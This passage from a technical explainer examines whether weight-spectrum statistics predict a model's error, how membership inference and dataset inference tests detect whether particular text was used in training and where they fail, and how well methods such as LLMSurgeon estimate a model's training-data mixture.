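Alpha is huge in the second row because the eigenvalues are all nearly equal, so there is no real tail to fit. The third row best answers the objection about ordinary training, because gradient descent produced these networks with nothing frozen. They were slightly more accurate than the first 100 networks, although their average alpha was 34 instead of about 4. Only their starting weights and the way the program stored the matrices were unusual.

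The starting weights may also help explain why most published models have alphas between 2 and 6, since most makers use similar standard starting weights. When Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the spectrum at the start of training, networks that started with higher alphas generally finished with higher ones. Training also has some effect, since networks that started above 6 moved towards the 2 to 6 range.

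### A direct calculation: rescaling one neuron

An exact example doesn't depend on any experiment. The following is a direct calculation for a plain ReLU network with no normalisation layers.

It uses the rescaling from the previous section, which multiplies one neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. For example, a neuron with a total input of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2 contributes 6 to the next layer. After rescaling, its total input is 30 and its outgoing weight is 0.2, so it still contributes 6. If its total input is negative, it contributes zero both before and after rescaling. The network's error is therefore unchanged on every distribution.

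The spectrum changes. Suppose the layer has five neurons whose incoming weight vectors are at right angles to each other, with squared lengths of 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4. These squared lengths are then the eigenvalues, and alpha is 2.9, as calculated above. Multiplying the second neuron's incoming weights by 10 multiplies its eigenvalue by 100, from 1.2 to 120. With the tail still starting at 1, the sum of logarithms rises from 2.67 to 7.27 and alpha falls to 1.7, which moves the layer from the theory's healthy range into its overfitted range.

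Rescaling one neuron changes alpha less in a large layer. If the tail contains 100 eigenvalues and alpha is 3, multiplying one of them by 100 lowers alpha only to about 2.8. But the examiner can rescale every neuron by a different factor. When the weight vectors are at right angles, this can produce any list of positive eigenvalues, and therefore any alpha.

Mason-Williams and colleagues prove a related result for rescaling a whole layer by one factor and the next layer by its inverse. This can make statistics based on size, including weighted alpha, arbitrarily large or small. It leaves alpha unchanged, because multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same number doesn't alter their ratios. Rescaling neurons separately can change alpha too.

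The free energy changes too. Suppose the final layer has two inputs and two outputs, and both eigenvalues are 1. Dividing one hidden neuron's outgoing weights by 10 can reduce one eigenvalue to 0.01, which raises the simplified free energy from 1.42 to 2.23. Wilson and colleagues' derivation applies only when the final weights are the smallest that fit the training data, and the new weights generally aren't. But an examiner without the training data can't tell which networks meet this condition.

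The calculation proves that neither alpha nor free energy determines a model's error, even when the target distribution is known exactly. It doesn't refute the survey's correlations, because ordinary training would rarely produce the lopsided neurons it relies on. Many makers use weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, and raising a squared length from 1.2 to 120 would greatly increase that penalty.

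### Noisy labels

Label noise is the share of training examples with wrong labels, such as complaints that a careless annotator marked as "other". Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, tested whether alpha can reveal it. He trained digit classifiers at 21 noise levels, three times each, replacing 0% to 100% of the training labels with random ones. He then trained classifiers on clean labels with 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. In both experiments he predicted each test accuracy from a line fitted to the others. The table gives the R-squared for these predictions.

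| Statistic | 21 noise levels | 180 combinations of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha of one middle layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of the same layer (how evenly its eigenvalues are spread) | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Overall size of the network's weights | 0.044 | 0.219 |

Alpha predicted accuracy almost perfectly when only the noise varied, and poorly when only the settings did. Loftus's explanation is that clean labels follow a few general patterns, which a network can store in a few strong directions. Random labels have no pattern, so the network has to memorise examples one by one and spreads the changes to its weights over many directions. In one comparison, networks trained on real and shuffled labels both fitted more than 99% of their training examples. With real labels, the first layer's alpha was 2.1 and test accuracy was 98.3%. With shuffled labels, they were 3.5 and 9.9%. The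 spectrum therefore contained information about a generalisation gap that training accuracy would not have shown.

Loftus also tried the method on CIFAR-10N, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with real annotators' mistakes. He calibrated a noise detector on classifiers with five known levels of random noise. Its estimate was off by 3 percentage points when about 9% of the labels were wrong, and by 9 points when about 40% were. Real mistakes are harder to measure because they aren't uniform. For example, people confuse cats with dogs more often than with lorries.

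The detector indicates how carefully someone labelled the training data. But it must be calibrated on classifiers trained with known label noise, and Loftus's second experiment shows why these should match the unknown model closely. If a different learning rate or width also changes alpha, an examiner who doesn't know the maker's settings can't attribute a high alpha to bad labels. Loftus's estimates of alpha for one typical network also ranged from 1.47 to 1.87, depending on where he set the start of the tail.

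Preen and Smith looked for a link between spectra and memorisation of individual examples. They trained fully connected networks of many sizes on photographs and on tabular data, and attacked each with a strong membership inference test. Networks with a higher stable rank, which is the sum of a layer's eigenvalues divided by the largest, were easier to attack. Stable rank was more strongly related to this vulnerability than the generalisation gap was. It could help someone decide which models to audit first, but it doesn't identify any of the training examples.

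### Applying the evidence to one downloaded model

A survey can measure how well a statistic such as alpha follows accuracy among the models people publish, which an intervention can't do because the experimenter decides which models exist. The survey's evidence is useful for choosing among published models even if changing alpha would not change their accuracy. But the prediction holds only for models that resemble those in the survey, and the ResNets in torchvision stopped resembling the older ones within about five years.

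An intervention can show whether accuracy depends on the statistic when other things stay the same. One exact counterexample, such as the rescaled neuron, rules out any guarantee. But it can't show how often such cases occur among published models, so the engineer can't use it to estimate how likely alpha is to be misleading.

The engineer would have trouble using either kind of evidence. The email classifier has two labels, so its final layer has at most two non-zero eigenvalues, too few to fit a power law. If its maker fine-tuned it from a public base model, the spectra of the other layers probably reflect the base model's training more than the emails, which makes them more useful for identifying the base model than for estimating error. Neither alpha nor free energy is in units of error, and both are the same for two companies that label the same emails differently. At most, the engineer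 could reasonably compare the classifier's layers with those of similar models. A layer with a far higher alpha than its counterparts may be untrained or damaged, which would be a good reason to test the classifier on labelled emails before using it.

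## Tests of whether particular data was used in training

The engineer plans to test the downloaded language model with questions about the returns guide that has been on the company's website for years. If the maker trained the model on the guide, the model might do better on these questions than on questions about next year's guide. Weight statistics can't show whether the guide was in the training data, because they don't identify individual training examples. The usual method is membership inference, which starts from how well the model predicts a particular document.

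### The loss test and easy text

A language model's loss on a document is the natural logarithm of its perplexity on that document, and is lower when the model predicts the text well. Training lowers the loss on the training documents, so the simplest test flags any document whose loss is below a threshold. This test requires token probabilities and one forward pass per document.

This test is unreliable because loss also depends on how predictable the text is. Suppose the model has a loss of 1.2 on a page of standard warranty terms and 2.4 on a customer's rambling letter. A threshold of 2 flags the warranty page as training data, but any model trained on other warranties would have a low loss on it. The test doesn't flag the letter, which could have been in the training set and still have a loss of 2.4.

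Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, evaluated the loss test on a CIFAR-10 classifier they had trained on half of the photographs. Across members and non-members, the test was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where it should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified no members. It is therefore better evidence that an example was not used in training than that it was.

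Some corrections take little compute and don't require another model. Min-K% Prob averages over only the least probable tokens, say the lowest 20%, so that predictable passages don't outweigh the informative ones. Another score divides the model's perplexity by the text's size after compression with the standard program zlib. Repetitive text is easy to predict but also compresses well, so the division offsets some of its low perplexity. Both methods account only roughly for a document's difficulty.

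### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), measures each document's difficulty by training reference models:

1. Draw many training sets from the same kind of data that the target model trained on, and put the document in half of them.
2. Train a reference model on each set.
3. Measure every reference model's loss on the document. Fit one normal curve to the losses of the models trained with it, and another to the losses of the models trained without it.
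4. Measure the target model's loss on the document, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. A high ratio suggests that the document was in the training set.

For classifiers, some tests replace the loss with log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class, because the values of this quantity follow a normal curve more closely.

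The table shows how this might work for the two documents above.

| | Warranty page | Customer's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of models trained with it | 1.18 | 2.40 |
| Average loss of models trained without it | 1.20 | 2.60 |
| Standard deviation in both groups | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Target model's loss | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.92 | 7.4 |

The letter's loss is at the centre of the first curve and two standard deviations below the centre of the second, so the ratio is exp(2²/2), or 7.4. The warranty page has a much lower loss but provides no evidence of membership, because models that trained on it and models that didn't have about the same loss on it. A ratio of 7.4 is modest evidence. If one candidate document in a hundred was in the training set, this ratio raises the probability that the letter was in the set from 1% to about 7%.

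With 256 reference models and a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training examples on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100. On a small language model trained for 20 epochs on Wikipedia text, it identified 1.4%. Each image classifier took about six minutes to train, so training 256 took roughly a day of computing.

A version that needs less compute trains only models without the document and tests whether the target's loss on the document is unusually low by comparison. At the same false positive rate, it detected at most a fifth fewer members of the training set than the full version. The examiner can train the comparison models once and reuse them for any number of documents.

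### LiRA on language models

For several years, researchers couldn't tell whether membership tests failed on language models because the tests were weak or because the models retained too little about each document. Training reference models at that scale was too expensive to settle the question. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 of them to find out. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and had between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and the largest training sets had over 20 billion tokens of web text. In each experiment, they trained every model on a random half of the same pool of documents, so they knew which documents each model had used.

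With 128 reference models, and target models trained for one pass through the data, as is common for large models, LiRA's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. That is better than guessing, but far too weak to determine whether most individual examples were used in training. The AUC did not rise steadily with model size. It was highest for the model with 85 million weights and only 0.553 for the model with 1 billion. More reference models would not have helped much, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

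LiRA scored above 0.7 only in less typical training conditions. On a model with 44 million weights, it scored 0.620 after one pass through the training data, and 0.744 when the model instead made two passes through half as much data. On a model with 140 million weights, it scored 0.797 after ten passes. Repetition therefore has a large effect on detection, and a text that appears on hundreds of websites may be easier to detect than one that appears once.

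Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 documents that LiRA most strongly marked as members of the 140-million-weight model's training set, and 713 were members. Half of all the candidates were members, so picking 1,000 at random would have found about 500. Many individual verdicts could also change with the random order of the training data.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio between a model's loss on test data and its loss on training data. A model's maker can therefore use this ratio to estimate the risk without running the attack, but an outside examiner who lacks the training set can't compute it.

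The same obstacle prevents an examiner from repeating Hayes and colleagues' experiment on an undocumented model. They knew the pool of documents, the architecture and the training procedure, and their reference models differed from the target only in which half of the pool they were trained on. Reference models trained on guessed data differ from the target in other ways too. If the target was trained on far more retail correspondence than the reference models were, its loss would be unusually low on every customer letter, including those it was not trained on, and LiRA would flag all of them as training data.

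Training time is a further obstacle for language models. Training 128 reference models, each with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, would take more than a year on the single chip assumed earlier. The engineer could train reference models for the small email classifier, and Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA works just as well when the reference models' training sets don't overlap with the target's. But the training sets in their experiment still came from the same distribution as the target's, which the engineer would have to guess.

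### Classifiers that never query the model

Without reference models, researchers testing membership scores on real language models needed some examples known to be in the training set and others known not to be. Many chose them by date, since text from before the model's training was presumably in the training set and later text could not be. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, by Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), shows how badly this can mislead. For eight published test sets, they built simple classifiers to separate members from non-members by the text alone, without a language model. The classifiers did better than the best published membership test on all eight, though sometimes only slightly. The table shows six of the test sets.

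| Test set | How members and non-members differ | Measure | Best published test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages from before 2017 or after 2023 | Members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Older books or books from 2023 onwards | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia pages from before March 2020 or after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
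| Preprints | Scientific papers from February or March 2023 | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Captions written mostly in English or machine-translated into it | Members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Old books added to an online library before or after February 2019 | Members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The clues could be trivial. On WikiMIA, checking whether a passage mentioned any date from 2023 or later was enough to beat the published test. The two groups of Gutenberg books were originally published in the same decades, but the library had changed the wording of its preface, for example by replacing the file ending ".htm" with ".html". Even with a gap of only one month, papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a conference template.

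The published tests may still detect membership, but their scores on these test sets aren't evidence that they do, since the same scores are possible without looking at the model. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *LLM Dataset Inference*, using Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile. The Pile is a public text collection with an official random split between training and validation data, so its members and non-members come from the same distribution. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of about 0.7 on WikiMIA, but close to 0.5 on the Pile's Wikipedia text.

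They then replaced WikiMIA's members with Wikipedia passages from the Pile's validation set, so the models had trained on none of the passages. The AUC was again about 0.7, which means Min-K% Prob was separating older text from newer text.

An examiner can use the blind classifier to check whether the suspect documents differ from the held-out ones. If it can separate them, a difference in the model's losses may come from the text itself rather than from training. If it can't, that is only weak evidence that the two sets are alike, because a stronger classifier might succeed.

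### Why the false positive rate is hard to establish

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that better test sets would not solve the problem. Suppose the company accuses a model's maker of training on the returns guide. The relevant false positive rate is the probability that the test would flag the guide if the maker had trained the same model without it. To measure that rate, the company would have to train models on the maker's data with the guide removed, but it doesn't know what that data is and couldn't afford the training.

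Researchers usually estimate a test's false positive rate by running it on documents that the model certainly didn't train on and counting how many it flags. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this estimate is wrong. In their example, half of all training runs without document x would produce a model with a low loss on x by chance, but every run would produce a high loss on all other documents outside the training data. A test that flags low loss would flag none of those other documents, so the measured false positive rate would be 0%, even though the true rate for x is 50%. The error can't be detected from one finished model, because its loss on x doesn't reveal how much that loss would have varied between runs.

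The substitute documents can also differ from the suspect one, as the blind classifiers showed. Choosing them from just before and after the maker's stated cutoff date reduces the difference, but few suspect documents date from that period. The stated date may also be wrong, and the maker may have collected some sources years earlier.

A more careful test compares a model's loss on a published document with its loss on versions that nobody published, such as the author's earlier drafts. But the final version may be better written, and publication also affects the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on Wikipedia and fan sites, but not the novels, would still have a lower loss on the published novels than on copies with the name changed, so the test would wrongly indicate that the model's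 maker had used the novels.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests also often flag examples that were not used in training but closely resemble ones that were. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test in court. The accused company could discredit the test by running it on similar examples the company had never used and showing how many it flagged.

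Zhang and colleagues' argument about proof is convincing, but a membership score can still help in deciding which documents to investigate. Their argument also depends on what counts as using a document. The novel's author might reasonably object to a maker training on whole chapters, even if the maker found them quoted on a fan site. The engineer only wants to know whether the returns guide is a fair test, so it hardly matters whether the model learned its contents from the guide or from a forum that copied it.

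### Designs with a known false positive rate

A data owner can avoid the problem by choosing something at random before publishing. Suppose the company adds a random nine-digit code to its returns page where no human reader will see it. Later, it measures a model's loss on the page with the real code and with each of 999 other random codes. It accuses the model's maker only if the real code is among the ten with the lowest loss.

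The false positive rate is then at most 1% for any model. If the maker didn't train on the page, the model doesn't depend on which code the company drew. The real code is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, and has a 10/1,000 chance of being in the top ten. In general, if the data owner draws the real text uniformly from a set X and requires it to rank among the best k, the false positive rate is at most k/|X|. The test doesn't require training another model or knowing anything about the training data.

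The code must not influence anything else on the web, so it should be meaningless and hidden. The method can still miss a page that was used in training, because the maker's cleaning software may delete hidden text or the model may learn too little from a single appearance of the code. The engineer must also add the code before the maker collects the page, though a randomly generated reference number that was already on the page might serve the same purpose.

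The order of a dataset can provide the same kind of randomness. Suppose the author of a benchmark shuffled its 500 questions before publishing them. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order is no more likely than any other to get the highest probability from the model. The engineer could compute the probability of the questions in that order and in 99 random orders. If the published order had the highest probability, the p-value would be 1/100. Large files would have to be split into pieces, but the test needs only 100 passes over the dataset.

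This test fails if the author sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, since a model might find that order more predictable without having trained on it. It also misses cases where the maker trained on the questions separately or in a different order. But the examiner doesn't have to prepare anything in advance, and the test directly checks whether the maker trained on a public test file in its published form.

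To watermark text, the data owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then uses slightly more green words than usual throughout the text. A model trained on the text picks up a slight preference for green words, which the owner can detect by counting them in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues cite work that could detect such training with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked.

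Verbatim extraction can test for training data without planted text. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long, distinctive passage word for word, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the plausible continuations were about equally likely beforehand, the false positive rate is roughly at most the number of prompts tried divided by the number of those continuations. With 1,000 prompts and a billion plausible continuations, the limit is one in a million. The continuations can't be counted exactly, but a passage of 50 unpredictable tokens has far more than a billion. Reproducing predictable text, such as a list of consecutive numbers, is not evidence that the text was in the training data. A model may also have learned a widely quoted passage from quotations rather than from the original document.

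Failure to extract a text is almost no evidence that the maker didn't train on it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the training documents that LiRA had correctly identified with the most confidence. Even for the easiest one to extract, they estimated that an examiner would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### Pooling weak signals over a dataset

Dataset inference tests whether a model's maker used a whole body of work, which is usually what an author wants to know. Suppose training on a passage lowers its score by a tenth of a standard deviation on average. A test on a single passage then has an AUC of only 0.53. But with 1,000 suspect passages and 1,000 comparable unused ones, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.045 standard deviations. The expected difference is 2.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.

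Maini and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Collect suspect passages and a held-out set from the same distribution that has never been public. Divide each set into parts A and B.
2. Run the model on part A of both sets, and calculate many membership scores for each passage, including loss, Min-K% Prob and the zlib ratio.
3. Fit a linear formula that combines the scores to separate suspect passages from held-out ones. This gives more weight to whichever scores work on this kind of text.
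4. Apply the formula to part B of both sets, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect passages look more like members on average.

The test takes a few thousand forward passes, or more if the scores include altered copies of each passage. The examiner needs token probabilities but not the weights. On Pythia models, the p-value was below 0.1 for every part of the Pile when the suspect passages came from the training data, and always above 0.5 when both sets came from the validation data. This is good evidence that pooling works when the two sets match, although a threshold of 0.1 is loose for an accusation.

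Pooling amplifies differences unrelated to training just as much. If the suspect passages were more predictable by the same tenth of a standard deviation because of their style, the test would give the same p-value of 0.01 for a model that had never trained on them, and adding more passages would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### A false positive on one author's blog

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, 2025) tested whether an ordinary author could supply a good enough held-out set. They randomly divided 1,400 posts by one blogger into members, non-members and a held-out set. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on the members for one pass and ran dataset inference on the non-members.

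The test falsely indicated that the model had trained on the non-members, with p-values of 0.002 or less, whether it used 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 passages from each post. A text classifier could barely separate the non-members from the held-out passages (AUC between 0.52 and 0.59), but this slight difference was enough to cause the false positives.

Zhao and colleagues point out that each post has its own topic and vocabulary, which could explain the result even though random shuffling should have removed any systematic difference. The t-test makes the problem worse by treating every passage as an independent observation. Twenty-five passages from one post about gardening are closer to one observation than to 25, so the test underestimates the uncertainty. Comparing whole posts would be safer, but the test would be weaker because it would have far fewer observations.

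A real dispute would be harder still, because an author's unpublished work is rarely a random sample of everything they wrote, and a dishonest author could choose held-out passages that differ from the published ones.

### Synthetic held-out text

Zhao and colleagues address this by generating the held-out set. They cut the author's posts into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffle them, and fine-tune a language model on some of them to imitate the author. They then give the model the beginning of each remaining passage, and it generates a new ending. The real endings form the suspect set and the generated endings form the held-out set, so both sets continue the same beginnings.

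Simpler ways of generating synthetic text failed. A text classifier could tell real passages from paraphrases by GPT-4 models with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.52 when a fine-tuned model wrote the endings.

Even this small difference would cause false positives, so a second step is meant to subtract it. One classifier learns to separate real endings from generated ones using only the text, and another also uses the target model's membership scores. If the maker trained the model on the real endings, the second classifier should do better. A t-test checks whether its advantage is larger than chance would explain. Without this step, the method reported that the model had trained on the suspect text both when it had and when it had not.

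The method gave the right answers on the blog. For posts the model had trained on, the membership scores raised the AUC from 0.538 to 0.556 (p = 0.01). For the other posts, they raised it only to 0.539 (p = 0.13). On 16 parts of the Pile, with a Pythia model of one billion weights, every p-value was 0.04 or lower for training data and at least 0.05 for unused data.

The paper's text says that the p-values for unused data were all above 0.1, but four of the 16 in its table are between 0.06 and 0.09. At Maini and colleagues' threshold of 0.1, those four would have been false positives. An auditor testing many datasets would need a much stricter threshold, but at 0.001 the method would have missed some of the real training data.

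The method also assumes that the text-only classifier finds every difference between real and generated endings that the target model's scores can reveal. Zhao and colleagues used a small classifier because larger ones overfitted the limited text. The target model is much larger, and its probabilities may reflect signs of machine writing that the small classifier misses. The second classifier would then have an advantage unrelated to membership. The method also doesn't answer the Harry Potter objection, because other websites may have quoted the real endings but can't have quoted the generated ones.

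This method removes the need for unpublished work but takes a moderate amount of computing. The examiner fine-tunes a generator with eight billion weights, trains two small classifiers, and runs about 2,000 short passages through the target model. The engineer could do this for the company's published help pages. A positive result would be a reason to test the model on newly written questions instead, and that decision doesn't need the standard of proof that a court would require.

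### Tests that need only text output

Tests that compare losses need token probabilities, which many hosted services don't return. N-gram coverage needs only text. The examiner gives the model the first half of a document, collects many continuations, and measures what share of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in the real second half appear in the continuations.

Suppose the returns guide continues "send the coat back within thirty days of delivery", which contains seven three-word sequences. If the model writes "return the coat within thirty days of delivery", it reproduces three of them: "within thirty days", "thirty days of" and "days of delivery". The coverage is 3/7, or about 43%. The measure depends less on luck when the model generates many continuations, but this takes more computation. For a 1,000-token document, generating 50 continuations of 500 tokens each takes about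 25 times as much arithmetic as one forward pass over the document.

However, a model could write "within thirty days of delivery" after training on any shop's returns policy. As with the loss test, easy text can score high on coverage even if it wasn't used in training, so the examiner needs comparable unused documents to judge what level is suspicious. The objections about dates, style and publication apply here too. Coverage is more convincing for long n-grams with unusual wording, where it comes close to verbatim extraction.

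Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, search a model's text output for the characteristic content and vocabulary of a whole dataset. They wanted a method that would work even if the model's maker deliberately concealed the training data. In their main example, a maker fine-tunes a model with four billion weights on 7,000 real conversations between doctors and patients, but claims to have used conversations written by ChatGPT. The maker might also paraphrase the real conversations before training.

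A standard test that uses a reference model gave the wrong result in this situation. Lower scores should indicate that text was used in training, but after paraphrasing, the real conversations averaged 0.411 and the ChatGPT ones 0.115. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the ChatGPT text, which made it score as more familiar than the data behind the model's training.

Their alternative has the model generate its own questions and answers, so that the auditor's prompts don't influence the content. It then measures how closely this output matches the owner's dataset in meaning and word choice. Some distinctive vocabulary survived paraphrasing, and Huang and colleagues report that the method did better than existing tests on medical and legal data. But it compares distributions, so a match shows that the training data resembled the owner's data, not that it included any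 particular document. If the owner is a clinic, for example, a model trained on another clinic's records might match just as well if both clinics use the same software and stock phrases.

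## Estimates of the training mixture, checked on models with known recipes

Membership tests concern one document or dataset at a time. The engineer may also want to know the domain mixture, which is the proportion of each kind of text in the downloaded language model's training data, such as code or Portuguese. A model that learned from almost no Portuguese would be a poor choice for a company with customers in Brazil.

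Some developers publish their models' training mixtures, or recipes. A researcher can test an estimation method on one of these models by estimating the mixture without using the recipe, then comparing the estimate with the published recipe.

### Classifying what the model writes

A language model learns to produce text like its training text, so the simplest way to estimate its training mixture is to let it write freely and sort the results. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, generated 100,000 texts from MAP-NEO 7B, giving it only the token that marks the start of a text, and sorted them with a classifier. They derived a formula for converting the shares of generated text into training proportions, but its coefficients weren't available for large models, so their experiment used the unconverted shares.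 The derivation also wrongly treats the average of exp(−loss) as equal to exp(−average loss). For losses of 1 and 3, the first is 0.21 and the second is 0.14.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, add a correction that an examiner can actually calculate:

1. Choose a list of domains, collect about 5,000 documents from each, and train a small classifier to tell them apart.
2. Run the classifier on other documents from known domains. Record the average probability it gives to domain j for documents from domain i. These averages form a confusion matrix C.
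3. Have the target model write many texts in response to neutral prompts, and average the classifier's probabilities over them. Call this list of averages p.
4. Find the mixture π, with no negative shares and a total of 100%, for which Cᵀπ is closest to p.

The last step is the label-shift correction described earlier, with average probabilities in place of counts. It assumes that the text a model writes in each domain, such as code, looks like real text from that domain. The correction estimates the mixture of domains in the model's own writing, so to use it as an estimate of the training mixture, the examiner also has to assume that each domain makes up the same share of the model's writing as of its training data.

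The method needs only text output, so it works on hosted models, and it takes little computation. A model with seven billion weights needs about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations to write 5,000 texts of 500 tokens each. This works out to under two minutes on the chip assumed earlier, but the actual time would be longer because generation uses the hardware less efficiently than the estimate assumes.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on LLMScan, their benchmark of eight models with published recipes. Their main score, overlap accuracy, is the sum across domains of the smaller of the true and estimated shares. If the true mixture is 80% web and 20% code and the estimate is 70% web and 30% code, the score is 70 + 20 = 90%. The table shows five of the models.

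| Model | Domains | Overlap accuracy | Without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 6 | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| OLMo-1B | 6 | 94.5% | 92.8% |
| Amber-13B | 6 | 78.9% | 77.4% |
| Pythia-12B | 17 | 66.0% | Not reported |
| StarCoder | 87 programming languages | 30.4% | 26.5% |

The correction adds less than two points to each six-domain model's score, so nearly all of that score comes from classifying the generated text.

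Luo and colleagues also estimated the mixture from membership tests by counting the documents each test flagged in each domain. The best test scored 40% on LLaMA-1-7B, and most scored about 35%. But giving each of the six domains an equal share, without looking at the model, also scores 35%. LLMSurgeon's 55-point lead over the membership tests is therefore weak evidence that it works well.

### Copying another model's recipe

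Most general-purpose models are trained mainly on web pages, so a guess based on a typical recipe can also score well. OLMo-3 is a good test because Luo and colleagues made all their choices using earlier OLMo models before trying it. Without running OLMo-3, someone could have guessed that its recipe was the same as OLMo-1B's.

| Domain | OLMo-3's true share | LLMSurgeon's estimate | OLMo-1B's recipe |
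|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 76.88% | 75.37% | 81.10% |
| Code from GitHub | 7.06% | 12.38% | 13.40% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.31% | 0.10% |
| Books | 12.60% | 3.44% | 0.20% |
| Papers from ArXiv | 0.82% | 0.09% | 2.30% |
| StackExchange | 2.60% | 0.40% | 2.90% |

For the copied recipe, the smaller shares add up to 76.88 + 7.06 + 0.04 + 0.20 + 0.82 + 2.60 = 87.6%. LLMSurgeon scored 86.4%. Its estimate for web text was very close, but it put books at 3.4% when the true share was 12.6%, and Wikipedia at 8.3% when the true share was almost zero. The copied recipe did even worse on books.

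The same comparison for other models gives mixed results. These guesses are calculated from the published recipes.

| Model | LLMSurgeon | Copying OLMo-1B's recipe | Guessing 100% web |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 95.1% | 90.7% | 81.6% |
| Amber-13B | 78.9% | 86.2% | 68.5% |
| OLMo-2 | 89.2% | 84.3% | 95.5% |
| OLMo-3 | 86.4% | 87.6% | 76.9% |

Over the four models, LLMSurgeon averages 87.4% and the copied recipe 87.2%. The second column uses a single guess for all four models, which anyone could make once OLMo-1B's recipe was public. Picking the best guess for each model after seeing its true mixture would be unfair.

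A high overlap accuracy can also hide large errors in the smaller domains. ArXiv papers made up about 2.5% of LLaMA-1's training data, but LLMSurgeon estimated 0.07%. This error barely lowers the overlap accuracy, yet it would mislead the engineer if they wanted to know whether a model had learned from scientific papers.

A model with an unusual training mixture is a better test of an estimation method, because guessing a typical mixture would give the wrong answer. Luo and colleagues trained three GPT-2 models on mixtures of seven domains. Books made up 70% of one model's data, compared with 4.5% of LLaMA-1's.

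| GPT-2 model | LLMSurgeon | Copying LLaMA-1's recipe | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75.6% | 53.0% | 82.9% |
| Mostly books | 50.2% | 26.5% | 44.3% |
| Mostly web | 87.5% | 75.5% | 53.6% |

LLMSurgeon was more accurate than the copied recipe each time, which is good evidence that a model's writing carries information about its training mixture. But for the model trained mostly on books, it still assigned half of the mixture to the wrong domains.

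The method may be more useful for comparing models than for measuring one. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of a GPT-2 model's training text with toxic text. The estimates were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, which are in the right order and only two to three percentage points too high. Luo and colleagues describe the first estimate as 97.1% accurate, but by that measure an estimate of zero would have been 95% accurate. They report no result for a model with no toxic text, so an estimate of 3% for another model would be hard to interpret.

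### When two domains look alike

LLaMA-1's recipe lists Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, separately from C4, a filtered selection from it. The scores above are for the two combined as one domain. When Luo and colleagues separated them, the score for LLaMA-1-7B fell from 95% to 42%, which is lower than the score of about 47% for an estimate that gives all seven domains equal shares.

A small calculation shows why. About 18% of LLaMA-1's web text came from C4 and the rest directly from Common Crawl. Suppose the classifier can barely distinguish the two, and gives the label "C4" an average probability of 52% on C4 pages and 48% on other Common Crawl pages. If the model's web writing matched its training data, the average would be

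0.18 × 52% + 0.82 × 48% = 48.7%.

To recover the share of C4 from an observed average, the examiner subtracts 48% and divides the result by 4%, the difference between the two probabilities. An average of 48.7% gives the correct share, 18%. An average of 50% gives 50%, so an error of 1.3 points in the observed average causes an error of 32 points in the estimate. An average of 51% gives 75%.

Generating more text reduces random error but not error caused by the model's style. If the model writes slightly tidier web pages than the ones it learned from, its text will look more like C4 no matter how much the examiner collects. Merging C4 and Common Crawl into one domain solves this problem because the estimate takes from Common Crawl whatever it wrongly adds to C4, leaving the total for web text unchanged. However, the examiner then can't tell how much of each was in the training data.

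Similar domains also cause errors on the Pile, even though the classifier for those tests was trained on the Pile itself. Full biomedical papers from PubMed Central make up 16.7% of the Pile's text in these 17 domains, and descriptions of research grants from the US National Institutes of Health make up 0.35%. For Pythia-12B, LLMSurgeon estimated 4.7% for the papers and 7.5% for the grant descriptions. Giving every domain an equal share would have scored 52% on this model, compared with LLMSurgeon's 66%.

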